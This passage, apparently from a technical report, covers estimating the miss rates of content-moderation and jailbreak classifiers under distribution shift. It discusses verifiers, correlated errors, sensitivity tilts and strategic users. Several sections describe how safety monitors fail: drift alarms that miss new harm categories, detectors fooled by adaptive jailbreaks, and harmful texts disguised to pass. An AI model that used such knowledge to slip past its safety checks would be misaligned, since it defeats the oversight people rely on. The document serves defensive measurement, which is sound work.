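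In a second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan varied the mix of labels. They used 9,999 comparisons between two answers, in which the first answer won about half the time, and changed the first answer's share of wins in the calibration data from 30% to 70%. The calibrated judge's bias ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, while the correction formula used by Lee and colleagues had an average bias below 0.007 throughout. Without any shift, the calibrated judge was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for the formula.

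This kind of shift can be far larger in moderation benchmarks. Harm is over a hundred times as common in the example benchmark as in the traffic. If curators chose texts by their labels, a judge calibrated on the benchmark would greatly overestimate harm in the traffic.

### Whether to add the weighted correction

These experiments seem to support opposite advice. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the doubly robust form because the label model alone almost never gave valid intervals on real conversations, while Landesberg and Narayan recommend the calibrated judge because unreliable weights add noise.

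Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams calculated their intervals. Guerdan and colleagues based the label model's interval only on the variation in its predictions across the target data, ignoring the uncertainty from fitting the model. Landesberg and Narayan found that similarly naive intervals for the direct method had coverage of 15% to 52%. When they refitted the calibration in each bootstrap sample and added the average residual from the labelled data, coverage rose to about 95%. The label model in the first experiment might have done much better with the same changes.

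The "direct" method adds the average residual to the average prediction, which is the doubly robust formula with every weight set to 1. Equal weights are correct if the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts of interest, but a curated benchmark is not such a sample.

Intervals are only part of the explanation, because on PRISM and DICES the Riesz version also had about half the label model's average error, or less. In most settings, the labelled data included some target conversations, and Guerdan and colleagues had compressed the text to 15 dimensions, so the weights had a reasonable chance of emphasising the relevant residuals. In the other experiment, the weights carried little information, and the judge's calibration already held for every configuration except the deliberately poor one.

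The weighted correction is most useful when the label model's errors also appear in the benchmark and the weights can reflect how common those errors are in the traffic. A calibrated label model is better when its calibration holds on the traffic and the weights are mostly noise. In the example traffic, the correction is worth adding because no correct weight exceeds 4.9, while a tiny error in the label model can double the estimated FNR. With a rich embedding and weights in the hundreds, the correction might make the estimate worse.

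Neither method works if texts with the same features become more likely to be harmful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests a system that answers user requests only when it is confident enough. Raising the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30% lowered the precision of its accepted answers to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, the relation between requests and correct outcomes changed while the mix of requests stayed the same, so density ratios could not help. Fresh labels restored precision after a 5% change, but the share of requests answered fell by roughly half.

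### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A company can also train a second model to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct. Write e(X) for the predicted chance that the verdict on a text is wrong. An unflagged text is harmful if its verdict is wrong, and a flagged text is harmful if its verdict is right, so

FNR = (sum of e(X) over unflagged live texts) / (sum of e(X) over unflagged live texts + sum of 1 − e(X) over flagged live texts)

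This is the label-model estimator with m(X) equal to e(X) for unflagged texts and 1 − e(X) for flagged ones. It has no weighted correction, so its accuracy depends entirely on whether the predicted chances are right on average.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) study this approach for services whose staff may not read users' texts. They ran three publicly available safety classifiers on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attempts to get round safeguards, and harmless prompts. The classifiers had average FNRs of 46% to 59% and FPRs of 6% to 10%. Faulkner and colleagues tested the second model, or verifier, on each dataset after training it on the other twelve.

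The best verifiers were versions of GPT-5.4 that saw ten labelled examples. Granite Guardian, the weakest classifier, gave correct verdicts 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right about whether its verdicts were correct 84% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 79%. On only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompt, did GPT-5.4 do better than assuming every Qwen3Guard verdict was correct. Even the best verifiers missed 27% to 38% of the wrong verdicts.

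The GPT-5.4 verifiers gave only yes-or-no answers, so Faulkner and colleagues measured calibration on smaller models. In the best case on a new dataset, predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 21 percentage points on average. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, but even a small remaining gap can badly distort an estimated FNR. If a verifier overestimated the chance of harm in unflagged texts by one percentage point, the estimate would include about 9,960 nonexistent misses per million texts of the example traffic, and the estimated FNR would rise from 29.5% to 83.7%.

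The predictions were more useful for ranking verdicts. A company could keep 37.5% to 52% of the verdicts with an error rate of 15% by choosing those the verifier rated most likely to be correct. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that their method is better suited to ranking and abstaining than to estimating a classifier's overall accuracy.

Another version of the verifier is designed for services where even software may not process the original text. It replaces each embedding with a noisy string of ones and zeros. In tests on three classifiers, this version could retain less than 2% of verdicts at an error rate of 10% for two of them. Hiding the text thus removed most of the information the verifier needed to find reliable verdicts.

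In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) predict a classifier's errors from its internal activations. They fit one simple model to texts that the classifier passes and another to texts that it blocks, since the only possible errors are misses in the first group and false alarms in the second. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, labeled the texts by applying a written policy.

On new texts from the same two datasets, the predicted chances differed from actual frequencies by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average. Reversing the verdicts that were probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe texts that the three classifiers had missed. A version that used only the classifier's score caught far fewer, because many misses had confident "safe" scores. A company that buys a classifier but can't access its activations would have to use this weaker version or the text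 itself.

Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average predicted chance of error equals the true error rate among passed or blocked texts if the predictions are calibrated to current traffic. They say this result does not hold under drift, when calibration may fail.

To simulate drift, ten categories of harm were left out of the training data, and each was gradually mixed into a stream of texts. A monitor watched for an unusual number of doubtful verdicts. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs with drift, when a median of 11.5% of arriving texts came from the new category, and raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift. Only 0.30% of texts in the example traffic are harmful, so a new kind of harm could account for most misses long before it reached 11.5% of the traffic.

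After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled a sample and refitted the predictors. Refitting brought performance back within tolerance in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels, and in 87 cases when they used all available labels.

When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, the monitor raised no alarm for two of them, material harm and fraud. By then its baseline for normal traffic already included earlier attacks. Without an alarm nobody labelled any texts, so nobody could tell whether the new ones were doing damage. Sandoval and Topcu note that they have not tested drift as it arises in live deployment.

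### Errors shared by the classifier and the label model

A verifier is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. If both label a harmful text harmless, the text is missing from both the estimated misses and the estimated total of harmful texts.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ be the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses, p₂ the share that the verifier misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Adapted to moderation, the formula is

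share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the company treats the verifier's verdicts as true labels, and the verifier never mistakes a harmless text for a harmful one. The estimated FNR is then

(p₁ − share missed by both) / (1 − p₂)

If the two models' misses are independent, this estimate equals p₁ however many harmful texts the verifier misses, because the verifier misses the same share of the texts the classifier caught as of those it didn't. If the misses are positively correlated, the verifier misses a larger share of the texts the classifier missed, so the estimate falls below p₁. When both models have the same miss rate, the estimate is p₁(1 − ρ). In the example, where the true FNR is 29.5%, a correlation of 0.25 would give an estimate of 22.1%, and a correlation of 0.5 would give 14.8%.

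Correlations of this size occur in practice. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge statements as true or false, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. Reading the models' activations made each judgement more accurate and so reduced the number of shared errors, but the errors were no less correlated. The statements were factual, such as comparisons of numbers, so the correlation for harmful texts could be quite different.

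Using a verifier from a different developer only partly reduces shared errors. With one way of reading the activations, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so a better verifier may also share more of the classifier's remaining errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge.

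Software can detect some shared errors without labels by asking each model to judge two opposite claims, such as "this text breaks the policy" and "this text complies with the policy". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models confidently say that a harmful text complies with the policy and does not break it, their answers are consistent, and the check misses the shared error. Gorbett and colleagues found that a model trained to treat opposite claims consistently produces few contradictions, even if it makes many errors.

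Human labels on the benchmark can reveal such an error, because the label model's residual is large even when the classifier also missed the text. This is the doubly robust estimator's main advantage over a verifier used alone, but it does not apply to kinds of harm missing from the benchmark.

The benchmark labels must also be independent of the models' errors. Sandoval and Topcu compared their corrected verdicts with human labels not used in training. Agreement rose in four of six combinations of classifier and dataset but fell in two, in one case from 98.7% of texts to 95.7%. The predictors had learned to imitate GPT-5 Nano, including its disagreements with people. An estimator that took its benchmark labels from such a model would count those disagreements as classifier errors.

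A company with human labels for some earlier traffic can measure how wrong its estimates have been in the past. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, propose a correction based on such a record, which can be added to weighting or to a prediction-based estimate. For each past period they subtract the directly measured rate from the estimated one. The average difference gives the typical bias, and its variation between periods, after removing sampling error, gives a standard deviation γ. For a new estimate with standard error s, the 95% interval is

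(estimate − typical bias) ± 1.96 × √(s² + γ²)

Suppose the company's past FNR estimates were five percentage points too low on average and γ was six points. A new estimate of 25% with a standard error of four points would become 30%, with an interval from about 16% to 44%. Ignoring the past errors would have given an interval from about 17% to 33%. When there are only a few past periods, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues resample them to allow for uncertainty about the bias. The adjustment assumes that the current bias comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it cannot account for a kind of shift that the company has never experienced.

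## What the estimate can certify, and bounds when the assumption is in doubt

A company that reports an FNR of 29.5% with a 95% confidence interval could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the estimate would approach the true rate if both samples kept growing. A stronger one is that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate 95% of the time. The strongest is that the company has certified the rate, so a regulator could rely on the interval without trusting an assumption that nobody can check.

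For the estimate to converge to the live error rate, covariate shift and overlap must hold and at least one of the two models must be correct. Valid confidence intervals usually require more. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) note in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* that the usual intervals for the standard doubly robust estimator of a treatment effect are generally valid only if both models converge to the truth. They study estimators whose intervals can stay valid when one model is wrong.

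Certification also requires each assumption to be testable with the data or guaranteed by the sampling design. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, consider the two assumptions behind the doubly robust estimator. Overlap is testable in principle, though this is hard with many features. The covariate shift assumption is untestable because the target population has no outcome data.

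### Same data, different miss rates

Two versions of the example traffic differ only in how many unflagged ordinary texts are harmful. In the first, covariate shift holds, and the number is 441 per million live texts. In the second, a new scam uses everyday wording, so the features do not distinguish it from other ordinary texts, and the number is 4,410. The benchmark, the mix of live texts and the classifier's verdicts are the same in both. The FNR is 29.5% in the first version and 4,850 / 6,959, or 69.7%, in the second.

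The company would see the same data in both versions. Its weights could be exactly right in both, since they depend only on the features, and so could its label model for the benchmark. The doubly robust estimate would then be 29.5% in both versions, which is off by 40 percentage points in the second. Double robustness doesn't help, because neither model is wrong.

No other estimator can do better. If a method's 95% intervals were valid in both versions, they would have to contain 29.5% and 69.7% each at least 95% of the time. Because the data have the same distribution in both versions, the interval would have to contain both numbers at least 90% of the time, and would then be at least 40 points wide.

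The same argument works for any other pair of rates. The FNR would be 0% if every unflagged text were harmless, and 100% if every flagged text were harmless and at least one unflagged text were harmful. A method valid for every possibility would need intervals at least 95 percentage points wide on average. The company could give a valid interval without any data by reporting that the FNR is between 0% and 100%.

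### What the flag rate can bound

The flag rate does limit the FPR, since false alarms cannot outnumber flags:

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence)

If less than 1% of the example traffic is harmful, the FPR is below 0.42%, which is about twice the true value of 0.20%. This bound requires no labels, benchmark or covariate-shift assumption. It does require a limit on prevalence, but that limit can be very loose. Even if as much as half the traffic were harmful, the FPR would still be at most 0.83%.

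The bound is less useful for particular kinds of text. The classifier flags 7.75% of sensitive live texts, so if at most a tenth of those texts are harmful, the FPR among them is at most 8.6%. The true FPR among them is 5%, 25 times the overall FPR. People who often write about illness or security could therefore have many more harmless texts flagged than the overall bound suggests. The classifier flags 86% of overt texts, and most overt texts are harmful, so the formula gives a limit above 100%.

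Unlabelled traffic gives no such bound on the FNR, because the harmful texts that the classifier misses are among the 996,000 in every million that it does not flag. If three in a thousand of these unflagged texts were harmful, the classifier would miss more harmful texts than it catches in the example.

### When the benchmark contains no harmful ordinary texts

Even if covariate shift holds exactly, the benchmark may not contain enough harm to give a useful upper limit. Suppose none of its 1,000 ordinary texts is harmful, which has a 61% chance of happening in the example. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harm among ordinary texts is the rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain none 5% of the time:

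(1 − rate)^1000 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.3%, or about 2,930 harmful ordinary texts in every million live texts. If the classifier misses all of them, and the rates for sensitive and overt texts are as expected, the FNR is 3,370 / 5,430, or about 62%. With the same benchmark, the usual standard error would give an interval of only 14% to 21%.

The FNR would still be 43% if the classifier caught as much of this harm as it could, rather than missing all of it. It flags only about 1,030 ordinary texts in every million live texts, so even if every one of those flags were correct, it would catch little more than a third of the 2,930.

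Enlarging the benchmark lowers the upper limits only slowly. Among 10,000 ordinary texts, the company would expect to find five harmful ones. If it found exactly five, the upper limit would be about 0.105% for the rate of harm and about 42% for the FNR, again assuming that the classifier misses all the harm in ordinary texts. These limits allow for rare harm, but they still depend on the covariate shift assumption.

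### The tilt

If a company can't verify covariate shift, it can ask how much the result would change if the assumption were false by a given amount. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh do this with a model called an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome, it multiplies the odds of harm at every set of features by the same factor, the tilt λ. If m(X) is the chance of harm in the benchmark, the chance of harm in the traffic is

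m_λ(X) = λ × m(X) / (1 − m(X) + λ × m(X))

A tilt of 1 means covariate shift holds. A tilt of 2 raises a 0.05% chance of harm to about 0.10% and an 88% chance to 94%.

Curators who choose texts partly by label create a tilt. In the earlier example of balanced sensitive texts, they kept harmful texts at 19 times the rate of harmless ones, so a tilt of 1/19 on sensitive texts would undo the selection exactly. The company could calculate that tilt if it knew how the curators chose the texts, but it could not do so from the data alone.

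Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh apply the tilt to average losses, such as the mean squared error of a prediction. In their paper on meta-analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues extend it to sensitivity, and therefore to the FNR:

FNR = (sum of m_λ(X) over unflagged live texts) / (sum of m_λ(X) over all live texts)

Both papers use the same tilt for all features from a given source. But the formula also works if λ differs between texts, for instance between those the classifier flags and those it doesn't. One would expect an uneven tilt if people reword harmful texts until they get past the classifier. The table applies several tilts to the example traffic, with kind and verdict as the features.

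| Tilt on unflagged texts | Tilt on flagged texts | Prevalence | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.22% | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42% | 41% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70% | 58% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.62% | 66% |

Even a uniform tilt changes the FNR, because harm is rare among unflagged texts and common among flagged ones. Doubling the odds of harm nearly doubles the number of missed harmful texts, from 881 to 1,711 per million, but raises the number caught by only 18%, since most flagged overt texts are already harmful.

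A company can also work backwards from a claim it wants to make, such as that its classifier catches more than half of all harm. The claim would become false at a uniform tilt of about 3.3, or at a tilt of about 2.5 on unflagged texts alone. The company then has to argue that a tilt this large is implausible. That would be hard if its curators chose texts partly by label, since their choices alone can create a tilt of 19 or 1/19.

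If the tilt can vary from text to text but stays within some factor in either direction, the FNR is highest when unflagged texts have the largest tilt and flagged texts the smallest. It is lowest in the opposite case.

| Largest factor by which the odds can differ | Possible FNR | Possible FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 29.5% | 0.20% |
| 1.5 | 20% to 41% | 0.18% to 0.23% |
| 2 | 15% to 50% | 0.17% to 0.24% |
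| 5 | 6% to 77% | 0.12% to 0.30% |

These ranges assume that the company knows the benchmark's rates of harm exactly, so sampling error would widen them. The FPR estimate is much more robust than the FNR estimate. If the odds of harm can be wrong by a factor of five for any text, the company knows almost nothing about the FNR but can still conclude that the FPR is below 0.3%.

### Using a known prevalence

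The data can't determine the tilt, so the company has to choose a range of values for it. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh suggest basing the range on outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target population. Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years among people with heart disease. The source data came from 430 people who had surgery after declining to join a randomised trial, and the target population was 337 trial participants who had surgery.

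Among the people outside the trial, 18.6% died within ten years. The analysis used rates for the target population from half to twice that figure, which correspond to tilts between about 0.39 and 3.5. The model's estimated mean squared error then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. The two groups were similar in age and many other recorded characteristics, so this wide range comes from doubt about the outcomes rather than from an obvious difference between the people.

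If the company knows the prevalence in its traffic, it can solve for a uniform tilt. It adjusts λ until

average of m_λ(X) over the traffic = known prevalence

If the tilt is uniform, a prevalence of 0.42% in the example gives a tilt of 2 and an FNR of 41%. But the same prevalence is compatible with tilts that affect only one verdict.

| Where the odds of harm differ from the benchmark | Tilt that gives a prevalence of 0.42% | FNR |
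|---|---|---|
| Flagged texts only | About 12 | 21% |
| All texts | 2 | 41% |
| Unflagged texts only | About 2.5 | 50% |

More complicated tilts would allow almost any FNR. Without further assumptions, a known prevalence gives only a lower limit, and only when it exceeds the flag rate:

FNR ≥ 1 − flag rate / prevalence

If 0.6% of texts were harmful, for example, the classifier would have to miss at least 31% of them, because it flags too few texts to catch the rest. The flag rate sets no upper limit on the miss rate, since every flag could be a false alarm.

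The company can narrow this down if its staff may review flagged texts. They would find that 51% of flags in the example are correct. Together with the prevalence, this determines the FNR:

FNR = 1 − flag rate × precision / prevalence

At a prevalence of 0.42%, the calculation gives an FNR of 50%, which matches the last row of the table. It needs neither the covariate shift assumption nor a label model, but it is very sensitive to the prevalence figure. With the same flags, a prevalence of 0.25% would give an FNR of 16%, and 0.35% would give 40%. The prevalence must also refer to the same traffic, period and policy. A figure from another platform could easily be off by more than the differences shown here.

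Another weakness of solving for a uniform tilt is that the tilt also absorbs errors in the label model. Suppose covariate shift holds and the company knows the true prevalence of 0.30%, but uses the faulty model that predicts harm in 0.3% of ordinary texts when the true rate is 0.05%. Because the model predicts too much harm, the company would solve for a tilt of about 0.41 and wrongly conclude that the benchmark's odds of harm are too high for the traffic. The estimated FNR would be 42%, which is closer to the true 29.5% than the 56.7% that the label model gives alone, but still too high.

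With two benchmarks, the company can use the known prevalence to solve for each benchmark's tilt, then compare the two FNR estimates. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that, as with the simpler comparison of benchmarks under covariate shift, a clear disagreement means some assumption is false, but agreement doesn't prove that the tilt model is right.

### How the tilt weakens double robustness

The doubly robust formula has a version for any chosen tilt. As before, the weighted benchmark corrects the label model's average over the traffic, but each benchmark text's weight becomes

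w(X) × λ^Y / (1 − m(X) + λ × m(X))

The factor λ^Y gives harmful texts λ times as much weight, and the denominator rescales the weights to keep the feature density correct. Because the denominator contains m(X), a wrong label model also makes the weights wrong. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that if the label model is correct, the estimate still converges to the right value for the chosen tilt, even if the density ratio is wrong. A correct density ratio alone no longer guarantees this.

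In the example, this has little effect. With a uniform tilt of 2, the faulty label model alone would give an FNR of 68%. Adding the correction with the right density ratio brings this down to 40.3%, close to the correct 40.8% for that tilt. The weights are almost right because the denominator is close to 1 for nearly all ordinary texts, whether the model predicts 0.05% or 0.3%.

The problem is larger where harm is common. If the label model predicted harm in 50% of overt texts instead of the true 80%, the true chance of harm after a tilt of 2 would be 89%, but the corrected estimate would be 93% because the weights would be a fifth too large.

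A different approach can achieve full double robustness by modeling the chance of selection given both the features and the label. The estimate then converges if either this selection model or the label model is correct. But the fitting method requires a selection model with a fixed number of parameters, which rules out the flexible machine-learning methods that a company would probably want for embeddings.

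### Whether a better estimator could help

No estimator can reduce the uncertainty about the tilt, because the data contain no information about it. But if covariate shift holds, a different estimator might be less sensitive to errors in the two fitted models.

Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, examine this possibility in a setting they call structure-agnostic, where the analyst has fitted models with errors below some limit but knows nothing about the shape of the true functions, such as how smooth they are. This is realistic for a company that uses a neural network, which may predict well for reasons nobody can describe mathematically. They study how large the best possible estimator's error must be in the worst case.

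For three standard statistical quantities, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that no estimator improves on a first-order correction, the family to which the doubly robust estimator belongs, without strong assumptions about structure. None of the three is an average under covariate shift. Jin and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, come closer with a result for the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it, which requires the same kind of calculation as estimating harm in unlabelled traffic. They show that the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of the order of

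(label model's mean squared error) × (source classifier's mean squared error) + 1/n

The doubly robust estimator achieves this order, so no formula that treats both models as black boxes can remove the product of errors. Jin and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation*, extend the theory to a wider class of averages, including some under covariate shift. The FNR is a ratio of two averages, so these results bear on its numerator and denominator separately.

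They are also less relevant to rare harm than to common outcomes. The 2024 proof assumes that the label model's predictions stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. In the example, that distance could be at most 0.05 percentage points if the label model is correct. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, which might matter a great deal here, so it doesn't rule out a substantially better estimator for rare outcomes.

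Researchers also disagree about how general the optimality is. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, study a model in which a treatment has the same effect on everyone. The usual method is double machine learning, which combines first-order correction with cross-fitting. It has the best possible error rate if the random variation in treatment is normally distributed. If it isn't, other methods can do better. *Open Problem*, a note from the same year, argues that optimality for black-box models is unproven even in this simple setting, because the existing lower bounds don't account for variance. Two fitted models can have the same total error while one is consistently wrong and the other is just noisy, and noise may distort the final average less.

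If the analyst does know something about structure, a higher-order estimator can be more accurate because it estimates part of the remaining bias by comparing pairs of observations, then subtracts it. *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2026) shows that this can help even without such knowledge. For two of the three quantities that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied, a second-order estimator is never noticeably less accurate than the doubly robust estimator in large samples, and is sometimes much more accurate. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because both estimators have the same worst-case order of error.

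This advantage depends on the bias being a squared error, which always has the same sign, so removing part of it always helps. The bias of a doubly robust prevalence estimate is a product of two different errors, and that product can be positive for some texts and negative for others. Removing only the positive part could increase the total bias. For treatment effects, whose bias has this form, Liu and colleagues do not find that either estimator is better overall.

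### Tests that can reject an interval but not validate it

The same comparison of pairs can serve as a test. Suppose the company gives ordinary texts half their correct weight and uses the faulty label model. Ordinary texts are then more common in live traffic than in the weighted benchmark, and the label model's residuals on ordinary benchmark texts are negative on average. A statistic that multiplies these two discrepancies across pairs of similar texts would tend to detect that the weights and the label model are wrong on the same texts. It needs no live labels, because the first discrepancy involves only features and the second involves benchmark labels.

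Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019) developed tests of this kind in *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters*. The tests require only the data and the fitted functions, so an outside auditor could run them without knowing how the company trained its models. When the bias is a squared error, the part that a test detects is a lower limit on the total bias. If that part is large enough, it is evidence that the interval contains the true value less often than stated.

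The test can't show this directly for a product of two different errors, because a bias it detects among ordinary texts might cancel against one it misses elsewhere. Liu and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. One is to assume that almost perfect cancellation doesn't happen, so that a rejection counts against the interval. The other is to test only the usual justification for the interval, that the product of the two models' typical errors is small compared with the standard error. If the test rejects this, the interval could still be right by luck, but the company has lost its reason for believing so.

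A test that does not reject gives no comparable reassurance, because it can detect only errors that its chosen functions of the features can represent. If the label model and the weights both fail on a slang term that none of these functions captures, the test will miss the error. Liu and colleagues explain that without assumptions about how complicated the true label and weight functions are, the bias could be on the order of √n times the standard error, or about 70 times for 5,000 texts. No method can then put a useful upper limit on the bias or guarantee useful coverage, however large the sample.

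This problem is worst for embeddings, because almost every text has a different one and the chance of harm could in principle change sharply between neighbouring embeddings. A company that sorts texts into only a few kinds can avoid the problem by estimating the rate for each kind from many examples. But coarse features make covariate shift less plausible, so the company would be replacing an error that a test might detect with one that no test on these data can detect. Any such test would reject equally often in the two versions of the example traffic, even though their FNRs are 29.5% and 69.7%.

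## Traffic from people who try to avoid detection

The two versions of the example traffic differ by a scam in everyday wording. Such a scam could appear by chance, but more likely it appears because the classifier stops obvious scams. People who want a harmful text to get through keep only the wordings that pass, which raises the tilt mainly among unflagged texts.

Ordinary drift can raise a classifier's error rate even though it is not aimed at the classifier's weak points. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules) and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assume that attackers do not tailor their prompts to the detector, so the spread of new jailbreaks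 was enough to cause the increase.

Retraining a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, without new human ones, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, when one harmless prompt in a thousand was wrongly flagged. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues note that the method fails on completely new attacks. It would also do badly against people who look for attacks the detector misses, because the detector would label those attacks harmless and then train on those labels.

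People who adapt to the classifier can make the estimate wrong by writing kinds of text that the benchmark lacks, giving harmful texts the features of harmless ones, changing their behaviour whenever the company changes the classifier, or trying repeatedly until a text passes.

### Texts that the benchmark lacks

Suppose evaders adopt a new kind of text that makes up 1,000 of every million live texts, and the classifier flags none of it. Overlap fails, so the label model has to extrapolate from other kinds of text.

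The company can at least tell that something is missing, because a source classifier would classify the new texts as live with near certainty. The company could then count them and calculate a range for the FNR. It would still be about 29.5% if none of the new texts were harmful, and 1,881 / 3,990, or 47%, if all were.

### Harmful texts that look harmless

Now suppose that one in 2,000 live texts, or 500 in every million, is a harmful text that replaces a harmless one. Each is disguised so that its features match those of ordinary texts and the classifier misses it. The classifier then misses 1,381 of the 3,490 harmful texts per million, so the true FNR rises from 29.5% to 39.6%.

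The company's data don't change, just as with the scam in everyday wording, so the estimate stays at 29.5%. The tilt is now 2.1 among unflagged ordinary texts and still 1 everywhere else.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this behaviour as a game. The company publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 to texts that pass and −1 to texts it flags. A person with a text x then chooses the version x′ that maximises

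f(x′) − cost of changing x into x′

Getting a flagged text through is worth 2, so the person rewords it if the cheapest passing version costs less than 2. The true label belongs to the original text and does not change. If everyone who sends harmful texts behaves this way, then

FNR after people respond = P(cheapest passing version costs less than 2 | Y = 1)

The doubly robust method estimates the share of harmful texts that pass the classifier unchanged. The benchmark contains no information about how hard it would be to change the others so that they pass, and for some it would be hard. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link might get the message past a filter, but the message would no longer serve its purpose. Using data on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, they trained a classifier that takes this difficulty into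 account. It beat a standard classifier when simulated spammers gamed the system even a little, although the assumptions about difficulty were only roughly right.

People can respond to the classifier without breaking the covariate shift assumption. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Someone who deletes an insult from a post has improved it, because the post is now as harmless as others like it, while someone who disguises the insult has gamed the classifier. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studies improvement, where changing the features can also change the true label, so covariate shift can hold.

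The logs may not show whether people have disguised their harmful texts or stopped sending them. Suppose the senders of 500 flagged overt texts per million reword them to look ordinary. The flag rate falls from 0.41% to 0.36%, so this change is visible in the logs, unlike the arrival of new disguised harm. The true FNR rises to 46.2%, but the estimate rises to only 34.6%. If the same people had stopped sending harmful texts instead, the flag rate would have fallen by the same amount, but the true FNR would be 35.4%.

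Both responses seem to have occurred in a Reddit experiment that gave users guidance on a community's rules as they wrote (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). Users submitted 13.0% fewer posts, and the automatic moderator removed 34.9% fewer. But if a user did submit a post, human moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove it. The paper suggests that some people gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others altered theirs just enough to get past the automatic moderator.

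### Traffic that depends on the classifier

A company usually wants to know the FNR of a new version of its classifier before launching it. It can run the new version on today's texts and estimate what share of the harmful ones it would miss, but people wrote those texts while the old version was in use.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this problem a general form. Let θ stand for a classifier and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use. The quantity of interest is the performative risk, the average loss of θ on D(θ). Strategic classification is a special case, in which D(θ) contains the versions of texts that people choose in response to θ. For the FNR, the company can estimate

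FNR of the new version on D(old version)

but what it wants is

FNR of the new version on D(new version)

Suppose a classifier misses 360 harmful sensitive texts per million, and an update catches half of them. On today's traffic, the FNR falls from 29.5% to 23.4%. If the senders of half the newly caught texts then find another wording that passes, the FNR rises to 26.5%, and half of the improvement is lost. The 23.4% estimate was still correct for the traffic it covered, which predates the launch.

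Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a classifier's overall error rate on its original data and on the data it induces. The bound depends partly on how different the two data sets are, which the company can't measure before the launch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make the more general point in their survey *Performative Prediction* that current data usually give no information about how another model would perform once deployed. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves guarantees from the original data alone, but they require knowing what type of shift the classifier will cause.

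Even if the traffic eventually settles down, it could settle into any of several states, so defining the FNR as the rate in the settled state would be ambiguous. Hardt and colleagues assume that the company moves first and people respond to a fixed classifier. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do best with emails that will still work after the filter has reacted. In effect, the spammers then move first, and the traffic settles into a different equilibrium.

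Perdomo and colleagues define another candidate, the performatively stable point, where the classifier is the best one for the traffic it produces, so retraining would not change it. A different classifier might still have lower performative risk, because it might produce traffic that is easier to classify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the model always looks optimal on the data it produces.

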